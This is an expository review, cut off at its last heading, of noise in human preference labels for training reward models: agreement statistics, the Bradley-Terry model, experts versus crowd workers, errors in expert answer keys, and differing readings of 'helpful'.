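# Label noise in human feedback data: effects of annotator expertise, presentation order and interface design

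## What a human label records and how it can go wrong

Human feedback data are people's judgments of AI model outputs. A person, called an annotator, reads one or more responses from a language model and compares, rates or classifies them, and the developer keeps the judgment as a label. Developers use labels to train models to produce outputs that people prefer, and to score models and automatic judges by how closely they match human opinion. Annotators may be crowd workers paid a small fee per task, experts in a field such as medicine or law, or ordinary chatbot users. The group from which a project recruits them is its annotator pool.

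Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and what the project set out to measure. Some of it comes from the items, since many pairs of responses are hard to tell apart. But the label for the same item can also depend on who gives it, when in a session they reach it, and how the screen is worded and laid out. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of annotator disagreement that similarly separates factors in the data, the task (including interface design) and the annotator. These factors can interact. For example, annotators from different backgrounds may label an ambiguous sentence differently.

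### The path of one preference

The most common label in training is the pairwise preference, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the technique into three steps. A developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally tunes the language model to produce responses that score highly on the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number predicting how much people would like a response.

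Suppose the prompt asks how to sleep better. The developer samples two responses, preferably from a recent version of the model in training, because preferences about a closely related model's outputs are more useful for tuning it. One response is a single sentence about regular bedtimes and caffeine. The other is a formatted plan with headings and bullet points. (Lambert uses much the same contrast to illustrate differences of style.)

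Software then shows the annotator both responses on a screen. This presentation involves two kinds of order. Item order is the pair's place in the sequence the annotator works through, so a pair may come up when the annotator is fresh or after a hundred similar pairs. Response position is where a response appears within the pair, such as first or on the left. The screen also fixes the question and the permitted answers. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint for a tie. Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, has a button for ties. It is not very clear how much these choices matter. Lambert calls interface design more art than science and says that researchers have not studied well how subtle changes affect users.

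The annotator now reads and makes a single choice, which reflects what they know about sleep, how they understand the instructions, whether they like bullet points and how closely they are paying attention. Many projects then discard some of these judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which collected preferences about how a chatbot uses what it remembers of a user, dropped 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Most projects also simplify the judgments. According to Lambert, researchers at Anthropic collected early preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal to train the reward model.

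After an annotator compares two responses, the record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Unless the project logs more, it does not include the position of the responses, the time in the session or whether the annotator hesitated. The chosen response is not necessarily correct, since the two responses may both be wrong, in which case the label only marks the less bad one.

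Researchers also use human labels as reference labels, often called ground truth or gold labels, which they treat as correct when they score a system. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, had three annotators compare pairs of responses and kept the pairs on which all three agreed as a "golden set" for checking AI judges. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models overrate their own outputs when they act as judges, used the mean score of three trained human raters as its reference. It also had a more experienced team label 210 of the items, and the regular raters matched that team on 91% of them on average. This is a sensible check, though it compares human labels with other human labels.

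### From labels to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of choosing A over B the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the formatted plan has a score of 1.5 and the single sentence a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator chooses the plan is about 0.73. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference. Equal scores give 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

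Training fits the scores to the labels. For each stored pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the chosen response. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the plan and 1.31 if the annotator chose the sentence. Training then corrects the score difference in proportion to the probability that the model gave the rejected response. That probability is 0.27 after a vote for the plan and 0.73 after a vote for the sentence, and the two corrections go in opposite directions. One vote against the current ranking therefore moves the scores almost three times as far as one vote for it. With 73 votes for the plan and 27 for the sentence, the corrections cancel and the difference settles at 1.

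So a score difference restates a vote share without explaining why people voted as they did. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out the usual, often unstated, assumption in reward modelling that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under that assumption, 27% of people actually prefer the single sentence. But the same 73 to 27 split would appear if everyone preferred the plan and 27% of the clicks were slips. It would also appear if people had no preference and the layout led 73% of them to choose whatever was on the left, where the plan happened to be. The reward model would learn the same score difference in all three cases.

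### Random error, systematic bias and legitimate disagreement

A slip is a random error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give an invented example in which an annotator marks claims as true, false or unverifiable. One claim is that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and the annotator marks it true on one occasion and false on another because of tiredness or distraction. Real annotators can also be inconsistent when they judge preferences. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs again after three days, they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Some of those reversals may be changes of mind rather than slips. Random errors have no consistent direction, so extra labels on the same item tend to cancel them out.

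Systematic bias does not average out as more labels are collected. Another example from Chew and colleagues uses the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and an annotator without it marks it false both times. Asking the second annotator again would not correct the error, nor would hiring ten more people who lack the same knowledge. Chew and colleagues class this stable tendency of one annotator as error between persons. It biases the whole data set to the extent that the other annotators have the same gap in knowledge. Preference labels also have their own biases. Lambert lists the undue influence of a response's opening words, a preference for longer responses, and sycophancy, in which people reward a response for agreeing with them or flattering them even when it is less truthful.

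Legitimate disagreement is a stable difference between annotators who each apply a defensible reading or value. For example, one person with a sleep problem wants a sentence they can remember, while another wants a plan they can follow. Classification tasks can produce the same kind of disagreement. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) imagine annotators who must separate evaluative religious speech from factual speech. "Easter is a Christian holiday" should be easy to classify, but annotators could reasonably put a sentence that expresses pity for some men and ends with "Bless them!" in either category. Kraus and Kroll expect the annotators' choices to vary with their backgrounds.

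There is some evidence that disagreement of this kind is common in preference data. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public data sets in which several people labelled each example. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. That share depends on where they drew the line between a mistake and a point of view, which is itself a judgment. Most developers cannot do such an analysis because the major public preference data sets contain only one label per example, either from a single annotator or merged from several.

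Whether a preference counts as bias also depends on the purpose of the labels. An annotator's preference for long answers is a bias if the labels are meant to show which answer is more accurate, but it is part of what is being measured if they are meant to show which answer users will enjoy. Researchers therefore have to choose the reference they will judge labels against before they can call any label wrong.

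These problems call for different responses. Extra labels help against random error. To reduce a bias, a project has to change something that produces it, such as the annotator pool, the instructions or the interface. Legitimate disagreement needs no repair, but the project must decide whether to keep the spread of opinions or whose opinion should count. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, makes a finer division into five categories: annotators who fail to follow instructions, annotators whose values differ, instructions that leave the answer open, items that do not contain enough information to settle it, and the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system filling in a survey of human preferences. Vague instructions and uninformative items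 lower agreement through no fault of the annotators. Yet Harvey and colleagues report from earlier research that some managers respond to low agreement by rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators and refusing to pay them, which does not make vague instructions any clearer.

### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Most projects have no independent record of the right answer, but they can give the same item to several people and count how often the labels match. Agreement between annotators has therefore become the standard measure of label quality.

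Take 100 pairs of responses and two annotators who each choose A or B on every pair:

| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Annotator 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators give the same answer on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.70. They would agree on some pairs even if both ignored the responses and clicked at random at their usual rates. Annotator 1 chooses A 60% of the time and annotator 2 chooses A 50% of the time. By chance, both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the pairs and B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50.

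Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out in a guide to these statistics:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, so the annotators' agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that.

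Kraus and Kroll recommend chance-corrected statistics over raw percentages, but kappa can mislead when one answer is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators marked 50 news articles for cues that might trigger cognitive biases in readers. One found the bandwagon effect, the pull of what many others supposedly believe, in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, a raw agreement of 0.90, but two people who mark a cue this rarely would agree 87% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.23. For negativity bias, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11, which suggests that they applied different thresholds rather than making scattered mistakes. A single coefficient would not distinguish these two situations, but the counts do, so it makes sense to report both. Because its labels were highly skewed, *Play Favorites* also reported how often all three raters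 gave the same label, which was 81% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, which needs two annotators who have both labelled every item, alpha accepts any number of annotators and any pattern of missing labels. This suits crowd projects, where each worker sees a small part of the data. Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. On a five-point preference scale with squared distances, "A much better" against "A slightly better" counts as 1, and "A much better" against "B much better" counts as 16.

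When two annotators use two categories and no labels are missing, alpha and kappa are nearly equal. James describes them as mathematically equivalent in that case, which is slightly too strong. Alpha calculates chance disagreement from both annotators' pooled labels, which in the example are 110 choices of A and 90 of B. This gives an alpha of 0.397, compared with a kappa of 0.400.

### From agreement to an error rate

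Disagreement of 30% does not mean that 30% of the labels are wrong. To get from one to the other takes assumptions. The simplest are that every pair has one right answer, that two annotators each miss it with the same probability e, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, with probability e², since with two options two wrong answers must coincide. Added together:

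agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

*DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward models, puts the usual agreement on human preference labels at 60 to 75%, citing studies from 2019 to 2023. If agreement is 63%, for example, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.37, where e is each annotator's error rate, which comes to about 24.5%. The table also gives the error rate that would remain after a majority vote of three such annotators.

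| Raw agreement | Implied error rate of one annotator | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.6% | 18.7% |
| 63% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 8.9% |
| 75% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| 86% | 7.6% | 1.6% |

*RMB* reported agreement of 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, so on these assumptions its annotators' error rate was more than twice as high for helpfulness. Where chance agreement is 0.50, as in the example of 100 pairs, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so a kappa of 0.40 corresponds to an error rate of about 18%.

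These figures are useful for orientation, but I would not rely on them heavily, because each assumption behind the formula is doubtful.

Some comparisons may have no single right answer. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two comparisons of summaries from the same data set. Every annotator chose the same summary in one, while 22 annotators split 11 to 11 in the other. If there were a right answer and each person independently missed it 24.5% of the time, an exact tie among 22 people would occur on about 0.6% of pairs. The tied pair was chosen as an illustration, so it proves little by itself, but it is hard to say what "error" would mean for that pair.

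The assumption that all annotators and pairs share one error rate is also unrealistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models correct labelling as depending on both the annotator's ability and how far apart the responses are. An average error rate can conceal differences in ability. An annotator who errs on 5% of pairs and one who errs on 36% also agree 63% of the time. When pairs differ in difficulty, the formula underestimates the error rate. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that nobody errs and the other half so hard that everybody guesses. Agreement is then 75%, from which the formula gives an error rate of 14.6%, but the true rate is 25%.

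Assuming that label errors are independent is the mistake with the worst consequences. Much of the research on noisy labels treats errors as random flips, and Chew and colleagues attribute this to how little is known about what causes them. Annotators who come from the same pool, read the same instructions and see the same screen have many opportunities to make the same mistake.

### When annotators share an error

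An agreement rate of 63% is consistent with an error rate of either 24.5% or 75.5%, because two annotators who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Choosing the lower figure assumes that annotators do better than chance, which is false for items where a bias misleads most of them.

Suppose that on one pair in five the worse response is much longer, and every annotator prefers it for its length. On the other pairs they err independently at 24.5%, as before. Agreement between two annotators rises from 63% to about 70%, but the true error rate also rises, from 24.5% to about 40%, while the formula now gives 18%. Keeping only unanimous pairs, as *RMB* did for its golden set, would help little here. With three annotators and independent errors, about 3% of the unanimous labels would be wrong. With the shared preference for length, about 38% would be wrong, because the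 annotators are unanimous on every pair where they share the error.

Harvey and colleagues note that agreement is evidence of reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) but not of validity (whether it captures the intended concept). Most of the researchers they interviewed knew this, but many still computed agreement and tried to raise it because they felt that outsiders would not accept their labels without it.

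Pursuing agreement for its own sake can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how a research team at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting its annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

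The way annotators are selected can have a similar effect. James warns that a uniform group of experts may reach high agreement while amplifying the biases its members share. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI made agreement with its own researchers one of four criteria for choosing data labellers. Such a criterion removes careless people, but also careful people who interpret the task differently from the researchers. Errors that the researchers and the remaining labellers share go undetected and raise the measured agreement within the selected group.

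## Experts and crowd workers as annotators

If a whole pool of annotators shares an error, recruiting from a different pool can remove it. This usually means replacing crowd workers with experts, who cost far more per label.

### What expertise can change

Suppose annotators compare two responses to someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Both read well, but only one warns that some combinations can harm the kidneys. A crowd worker without medical training can judge little beyond clarity and confidence, so they may prefer the response without the warning because it is more fluent. A pharmacist is likely to notice the omission. The pharmacist may also care more about safety warnings and less about a friendly tone, and may take longer to decide.

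Experts catch errors that checking only the final answer would miss. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired subject experts at $250 an hour to label AI responses to questions about images. On exam and mathematics questions, the experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of the solutions they read that ended in the correct answer. The team did not give the same solutions to crowd workers, so the figure does not show how many of these flaws non-experts would have found.

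Experts may also need a lot of time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare work from their own occupations, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, some made by AI models and some by people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The professionals judged correctness, but they often considered structure, style, format and aesthetics too. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for aesthetics such as slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. The result therefore depended on how much weight the professionals gave each quality.

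### Knowledge, training and attention

A project that hires experts usually also screens and trains them. The professionals who joined GDPval needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. If their labels are better than those of crowd workers, the reason could be professional knowledge, the training or the selection of careful people.

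In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators label three similar sets of preference pairs with different levels of support. They then measured how much each set improved a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4. When they also saw AI-written notes on what a good response to each prompt should contain, it rose to 72.1. Under the full protocol, which required a search engine for fact-checking and allowed help from AI assistants, it rose to 74.2. Beforehand, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Time and a search engine may therefore substitute for some of what experts know. However, the experiment measured the trained model rather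 than the accuracy of the labels, and the AI assistants may have influenced the annotators' judgments.

Experts also need to learn what counts as an error in a labelling task. In pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, some annotators raised doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture did not show which. Yasunaga and colleagues then told annotators to look for omissions as well as mistakes and to concentrate on major ones. The share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Part of that rise may have occurred because the annotators were answering a narrower question.

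Attention is a separate matter from both knowledge and training. Chatbot users know what they wanted from their own question, but nobody checks whether they compare the responses carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe this with a simple model:

P(user chooses response 1) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of the population that would prefer response 1, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random with equal odds) to 1 (full attention). If p is 0.8 and η is 0.5, the user chooses response 1 with probability 0.65.

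Labels alone cannot separate a user's attentiveness from the population's preference. A user who prefers model A's responses to model B's 60% of the time could be fully attentive in a population that prefers A 60% of the time, or could have an attentiveness of 0.2 in a population that always prefers A. Cai and Li therefore pair a stronger model with a weaker one, estimate separately how often careful people prefer the stronger one, and filter out users whose choices look close to random. This filter would also remove an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style about half the time.

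### The same comparisons labelled by both pools

The MultiPref data set lets researchers compare experts with crowd workers directly, because both groups labelled the same 10,461 pairwise comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models that uses the data, reports that two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison, from a total of 227 annotators, and that the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant domain. The annotators also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately.

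MultiPref was created on the assumption that annotators within each group did not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this assumption and found that it did not hold, with the two experts giving different labels on 50.1% of the comparisons. A tie counts as a label, so agreement is harder to reach than in a choice between two options, but many of the conflicts are substantial. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) set aside pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, and still found annotators favouring different responses on about 39% of MultiPref pairs.

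With only two experts, any disagreement leaves no majority. Jha's main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, and on the other 14.4% one pair chose a winner while the other called a tie.

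Jha describes the 9.2% as a floor because the restriction keeps the easier comparisons. Where annotators of the same kind cannot agree, the responses are probably closer or the question more ambiguous, and the two pools are likely to conflict more often. Including those comparisons requires a rule for turning a split pair of labels into one label, and the choice of rule makes a great difference:

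| Rule for a split pair of labels | Different label | Opposite winner | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the comparison | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 2.5% is consistent with the floor because it comes from the same 265 comparisons. If every split counts as a tie, the two pairs can have opposite winners only where both were unanimous, and those 265 comparisons are 2.5% of the 10,461. The 29.8% comes from the rule that Jha used to rank the models. If the crowd workers split between A and B and both experts chose B, this rule records A for the crowd and counts a conflict, although one crowd worker agreed with the experts. Such conflicts are common because B won 1.78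 times as often as A in the data.

It is less clear how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise. Two pairs of annotators from the same pool would also contradict each other sometimes. If annotators agree on 70% of choices between two options and their errors are independent, each has an error rate of 18.4%. Two pairs from this pool would both be unanimous on 49% of comparisons and would name opposite winners on 4.5%. The reversals would therefore make up 9.2% of the comparisons on which both pairs were unanimous, the same rate that Jha observed between experts and crowd workers. The exact match is a coincidence, and real comparisons include ties and vary in difficulty, but a reversal rate of this size could arise without any difference between the pools. Jha reports no baseline for pairs from the same pool. A fairer test would compare the rates of disagreement between one expert and one crowd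 worker, between two experts, and between two crowd workers.

Jha's second data set is another reason for caution. It contains 246 items from MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. On each item, the benchmark's authors agreed among themselves, as did a group of recruited experts. But the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of the items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. Neither group consisted of ordinary crowd workers, yet they contradicted each other almost as often as the experts and crowd workers in MultiPref did.

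Jha also reports that the disagreement in MultiPref was no more common when the two models were close in quality than when they were far apart. The rate was 48% in the closest third, 50% in the middle third and 51% in the third furthest apart. These rates average about 50%, which fits the last rule in the table, not the one used for the ranking, so they may partly reflect how the last rule treats splits.

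### Why the ranking of models did not change

In MultiPref, expert labels and crowd labels produced the same ranking of the six models. In MT-Bench, which covers six different models, the authors' labels and the recruited experts' labels also produced identical rankings. Each model's win rate in MultiPref averages thousands of labels, so the comparisons it loses when crowd workers replace experts can be offset by others it gains. Using crowd labels instead of expert labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so random variation alone should produce shifts of roughly one point. The larger shifts are some evidence that the two groups of annotators differ systematically, though only slightly.

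Two neighbouring models swap places only when their scores shift by amounts that differ by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates the standard deviation of this difference at 2.6 points. In MultiPref the gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most pairs were unlikely to swap. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping but did not.

The ranking of a longer list would be more likely to change because the models' scores would be closer together. The six models span about 20 points. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. If the nine pairs are treated as independent, the probability that at least one swaps is about 0.86. With twenty models, the gaps shrink to 1.1 points and the probability rises to 0.9997.

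I would treat these as rough estimates. Jha checks the method on six models, but the result does little to confirm it. The method gives a 28.1% chance of a change, and resampling the real comparisons gives 28.2%, but the first figure is calculated as if the models were evenly spaced, which they were not. With the real gaps, the same calculation gives about 60%. A change can also be minor, because a displaced model on a list of twenty may only have swapped with another that was practically its equal. Still, a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence about longer lists, and even weaker evidence about the individual labels that a reward model learns from.

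### AI judges agreed more with the crowd

When developers check an AI judge against human labels, the result depends partly on whose labels they use. Jha ran three open-weight models as judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
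| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures exclude comparisons on which a judge changed its choice when the two responses swapped positions. When Jha included them, the differences fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the confidence intervals for two of the judges reached zero. Jha also reports that an earlier run of the second judge, on half as many comparisons, showed no clear difference. The lean towards the crowd is consistent in direction but small. Changing only one judge's required answer format had a far larger effect: it gave the same answer as before on just 47.2% of 500 items.

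Nobody knows why the judge models lean this way. Jha first suggested that noise in the labels was responsible, but withdrew the explanation because it predicted a larger difference for the more consistent judges, and the difference was smaller for them. The models may also lean this way because they learned from crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data the models' developers had used.

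### How often experts agree with one another

If expertise led people to the correct label, experts should mostly agree. The studies that report agreement among experts give fairly modest figures.

The largest body of data comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which physicians marked whether an AI response met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In a smaller medical project, *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five clinical raters each ranked six AI answers to the same questions.

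| Annotators and data | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, HealthBench | Criterion met or not | No split on 77.5% of cases |
| Professionals in 44 occupations, GDPval | Better of two pieces of work, or a tie | 70.8%, with half credit when only one grader chose a tie |
| Subject experts, Multimodal RewardBench | Response correct or not | All three agreed on 75% |
| Clinical raters, DIYHealth | Rank from 1 to 6 | Kappa mostly 0.61 to 0.80, with ranks one apart counted as agreement |
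| Experts with graduate degrees, MultiPref | Better of two responses, or a tie | 49.9% |

The figures are not directly comparable. HealthBench physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians who ignored the responses would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore only about 0.37. In GDPval, two graders who picked at random between a win, a loss and a tie would score 56%. The Multimodal RewardBench figure is stricter because it requires three people to agree. They were unanimous on 75% of items, which means that any two of them agreed on about 83%. The DIYHealth criterion is much more lenient. If one rater ranks two answers third and fourth and another rater reverses them, the study counts both ranks as agreement, even though the raters prefer opposite answers.

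GDPval is the closest of these to ordinary professional work, since its occupations include law, nursing and software development. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier for graders to tell apart from a human professional's. As models improve, experts may therefore agree less often even if their skill stays the same.

In HealthBench, differences between individual physicians explained little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that 2.4% of the variation in labels came from some physicians being more lenient than others, compared with 15.8% from the criterion. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences in quality between responses as well as disagreement, because their model has no term for the individual case. When they removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage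 points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more when marking cases in their own specialty, but this test is weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person marked.

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the case mattered more, multiplying the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. More complete cases might therefore raise agreement more than better-qualified annotators would, although missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some disagreement will probably remain whatever the project does. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75.3% of cases overall and on 48% of cases with borderline abnormalities.

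### Errors in answer keys written by experts

Expert reference labels can be wrong even in mathematics, where most questions have a definite answer. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and took 10% as a conservative estimate. A notice dated 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

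The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, which together make up 42% of the set. The errors affected 19 of the 50 most difficult research problems and 128 of the 300 others.

An error can lie in a problem's wording or in the program that checks the answer, as well as in the answer itself, so fewer than 42% of the answers may have been wrong. Still, the error rate was more than four times what Epoch AI had considered a cautious estimate, even though experts had already vetted the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a secondhand summary, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. If so, the errors mainly made models look less capable than they were.

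Proofs are even harder to grade because the grader has to decide how serious a flaw is. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and looked easy to repair, but some answers were borderline.

### Greater accuracy or different priorities

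When experts and crowd workers prefer different responses, the experts may have noticed something the crowd workers missed, or both groups may have understood the responses equally well but wanted different things from them. On a tax question, for example, an accountant might reject a response because it gives the wrong allowance, or because it leaves out exceptions that most readers would never need. The wrong allowance makes the response worse for everyone, but leaving out the exceptions might make it better for an ordinary reader. A model trained on the accountant's labels would learn to include them anyway.

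There is evidence for both explanations. The flawed solutions in Multimodal RewardBench show that expert knowledge can reveal real errors, and the Skywork experiment suggests that annotators produce more useful labels when they can check facts. But GDPval's professionals judged layout and style as well as substance, and MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other on half the comparisons. MultiPref's overall preferences cannot show which explanation is right, because the dataset has no independent record of which response was better.

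The most informative test would use items with answers that researchers can check, such as calculations, code that must pass a set of tests or well-documented facts. Experts and crowd workers would compare a correct response with an incorrect one. If the experts are more accurate, they should choose the correct response more often. Both groups should also compare pairs of correct responses that differ in length, tone or detail. If the groups' choices differ only on these pairs, that would suggest they have different priorities. To measure resistance to fluent errors, researchers could show half of each group the incorrect response in polished prose and the other half the same error in plain prose.

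Asking about correctness and preference separately would also help. For general questions about images, Yasunaga and colleagues had annotators first judge whether each response was correct and then say which was better. MultiPref's separate truthfulness labels allow a similar analysis of existing data. If experts and crowd workers differ mainly on truthfulness, a difference in knowledge is the more likely cause. If they agree on truthfulness but still prefer different responses overall, that would suggest they weigh the criteria differently.

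For advice and other open-ended responses, researchers could tell crowd workers about the problem an expert noticed and ask them to choose again. Workers who change their minds probably lacked that information, and those who still prefer the same response probably have other priorities. Some would switch just because the comment came from an expert, so a comparison group should receive an expert comment that is irrelevant to which response is better.

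## Annotators' backgrounds, values and readings of the criteria

Two annotators who know the same facts and read with equal care can still label a response differently. They may hold different values. For example, both might notice that a joke plays on a stereotype, but only one might object to it. They may also set different thresholds. If two people rank ten responses in the same order from least to most harmful, the stricter one might mark six as unsafe and the more lenient one only two. Finally, they may interpret the question differently.

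An annotator's strictness affects ratings and yes-or-no labels but largely cancels out of pairwise preferences, because the same person judges both responses. It can still influence how often someone calls a tie. Disagreement that runs mostly in one direction is one sign of a difference in strictness. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared experts' safety labels with the majority label of a crowd on 350 chatbot conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%, so the experts probably applied a stricter standard.

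### Three readings of "helpful"

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user writes that they have just failed their driving test for the third time. Response A explains how examiners mark the test and which faults most often lead to a fail. Response B sympathises and suggests booking a lesson on the faults listed on the user's result sheet. Three annotators would all give the responses the same scores out of ten for each quality:

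| Meaning of "helpful" | Response A | Response B | Choice of the annotator who reads it this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 8 | 4 | A |
| Emotionally supportive | 2 | 8 | B |
| Actionable | 5 | 6 | B, narrowly |

Three annotators can agree about everything in responses A and B and still vote differently because they interpret "helpful" differently. If one takes it to mean "informative" and votes for A, while the other two interpret it differently and vote for B, B wins. Replacing one of those two with another annotator who takes it to mean "informative" would make A win. A reward model trained on such votes learns the mix of meanings in the annotator pool.

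Different values could produce the same votes. All three annotators might understand "helpful" to cover all three qualities but weight them differently. A project can tell whether annotators differ in their values or in their reading of the word by defining it. Differences in reading should then disappear, but annotators with different values may apply the definition and still object that it rewards the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that differences in values may justify tailoring models to different users, while differences in reading require a better question.

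### Attitudes and offensive language

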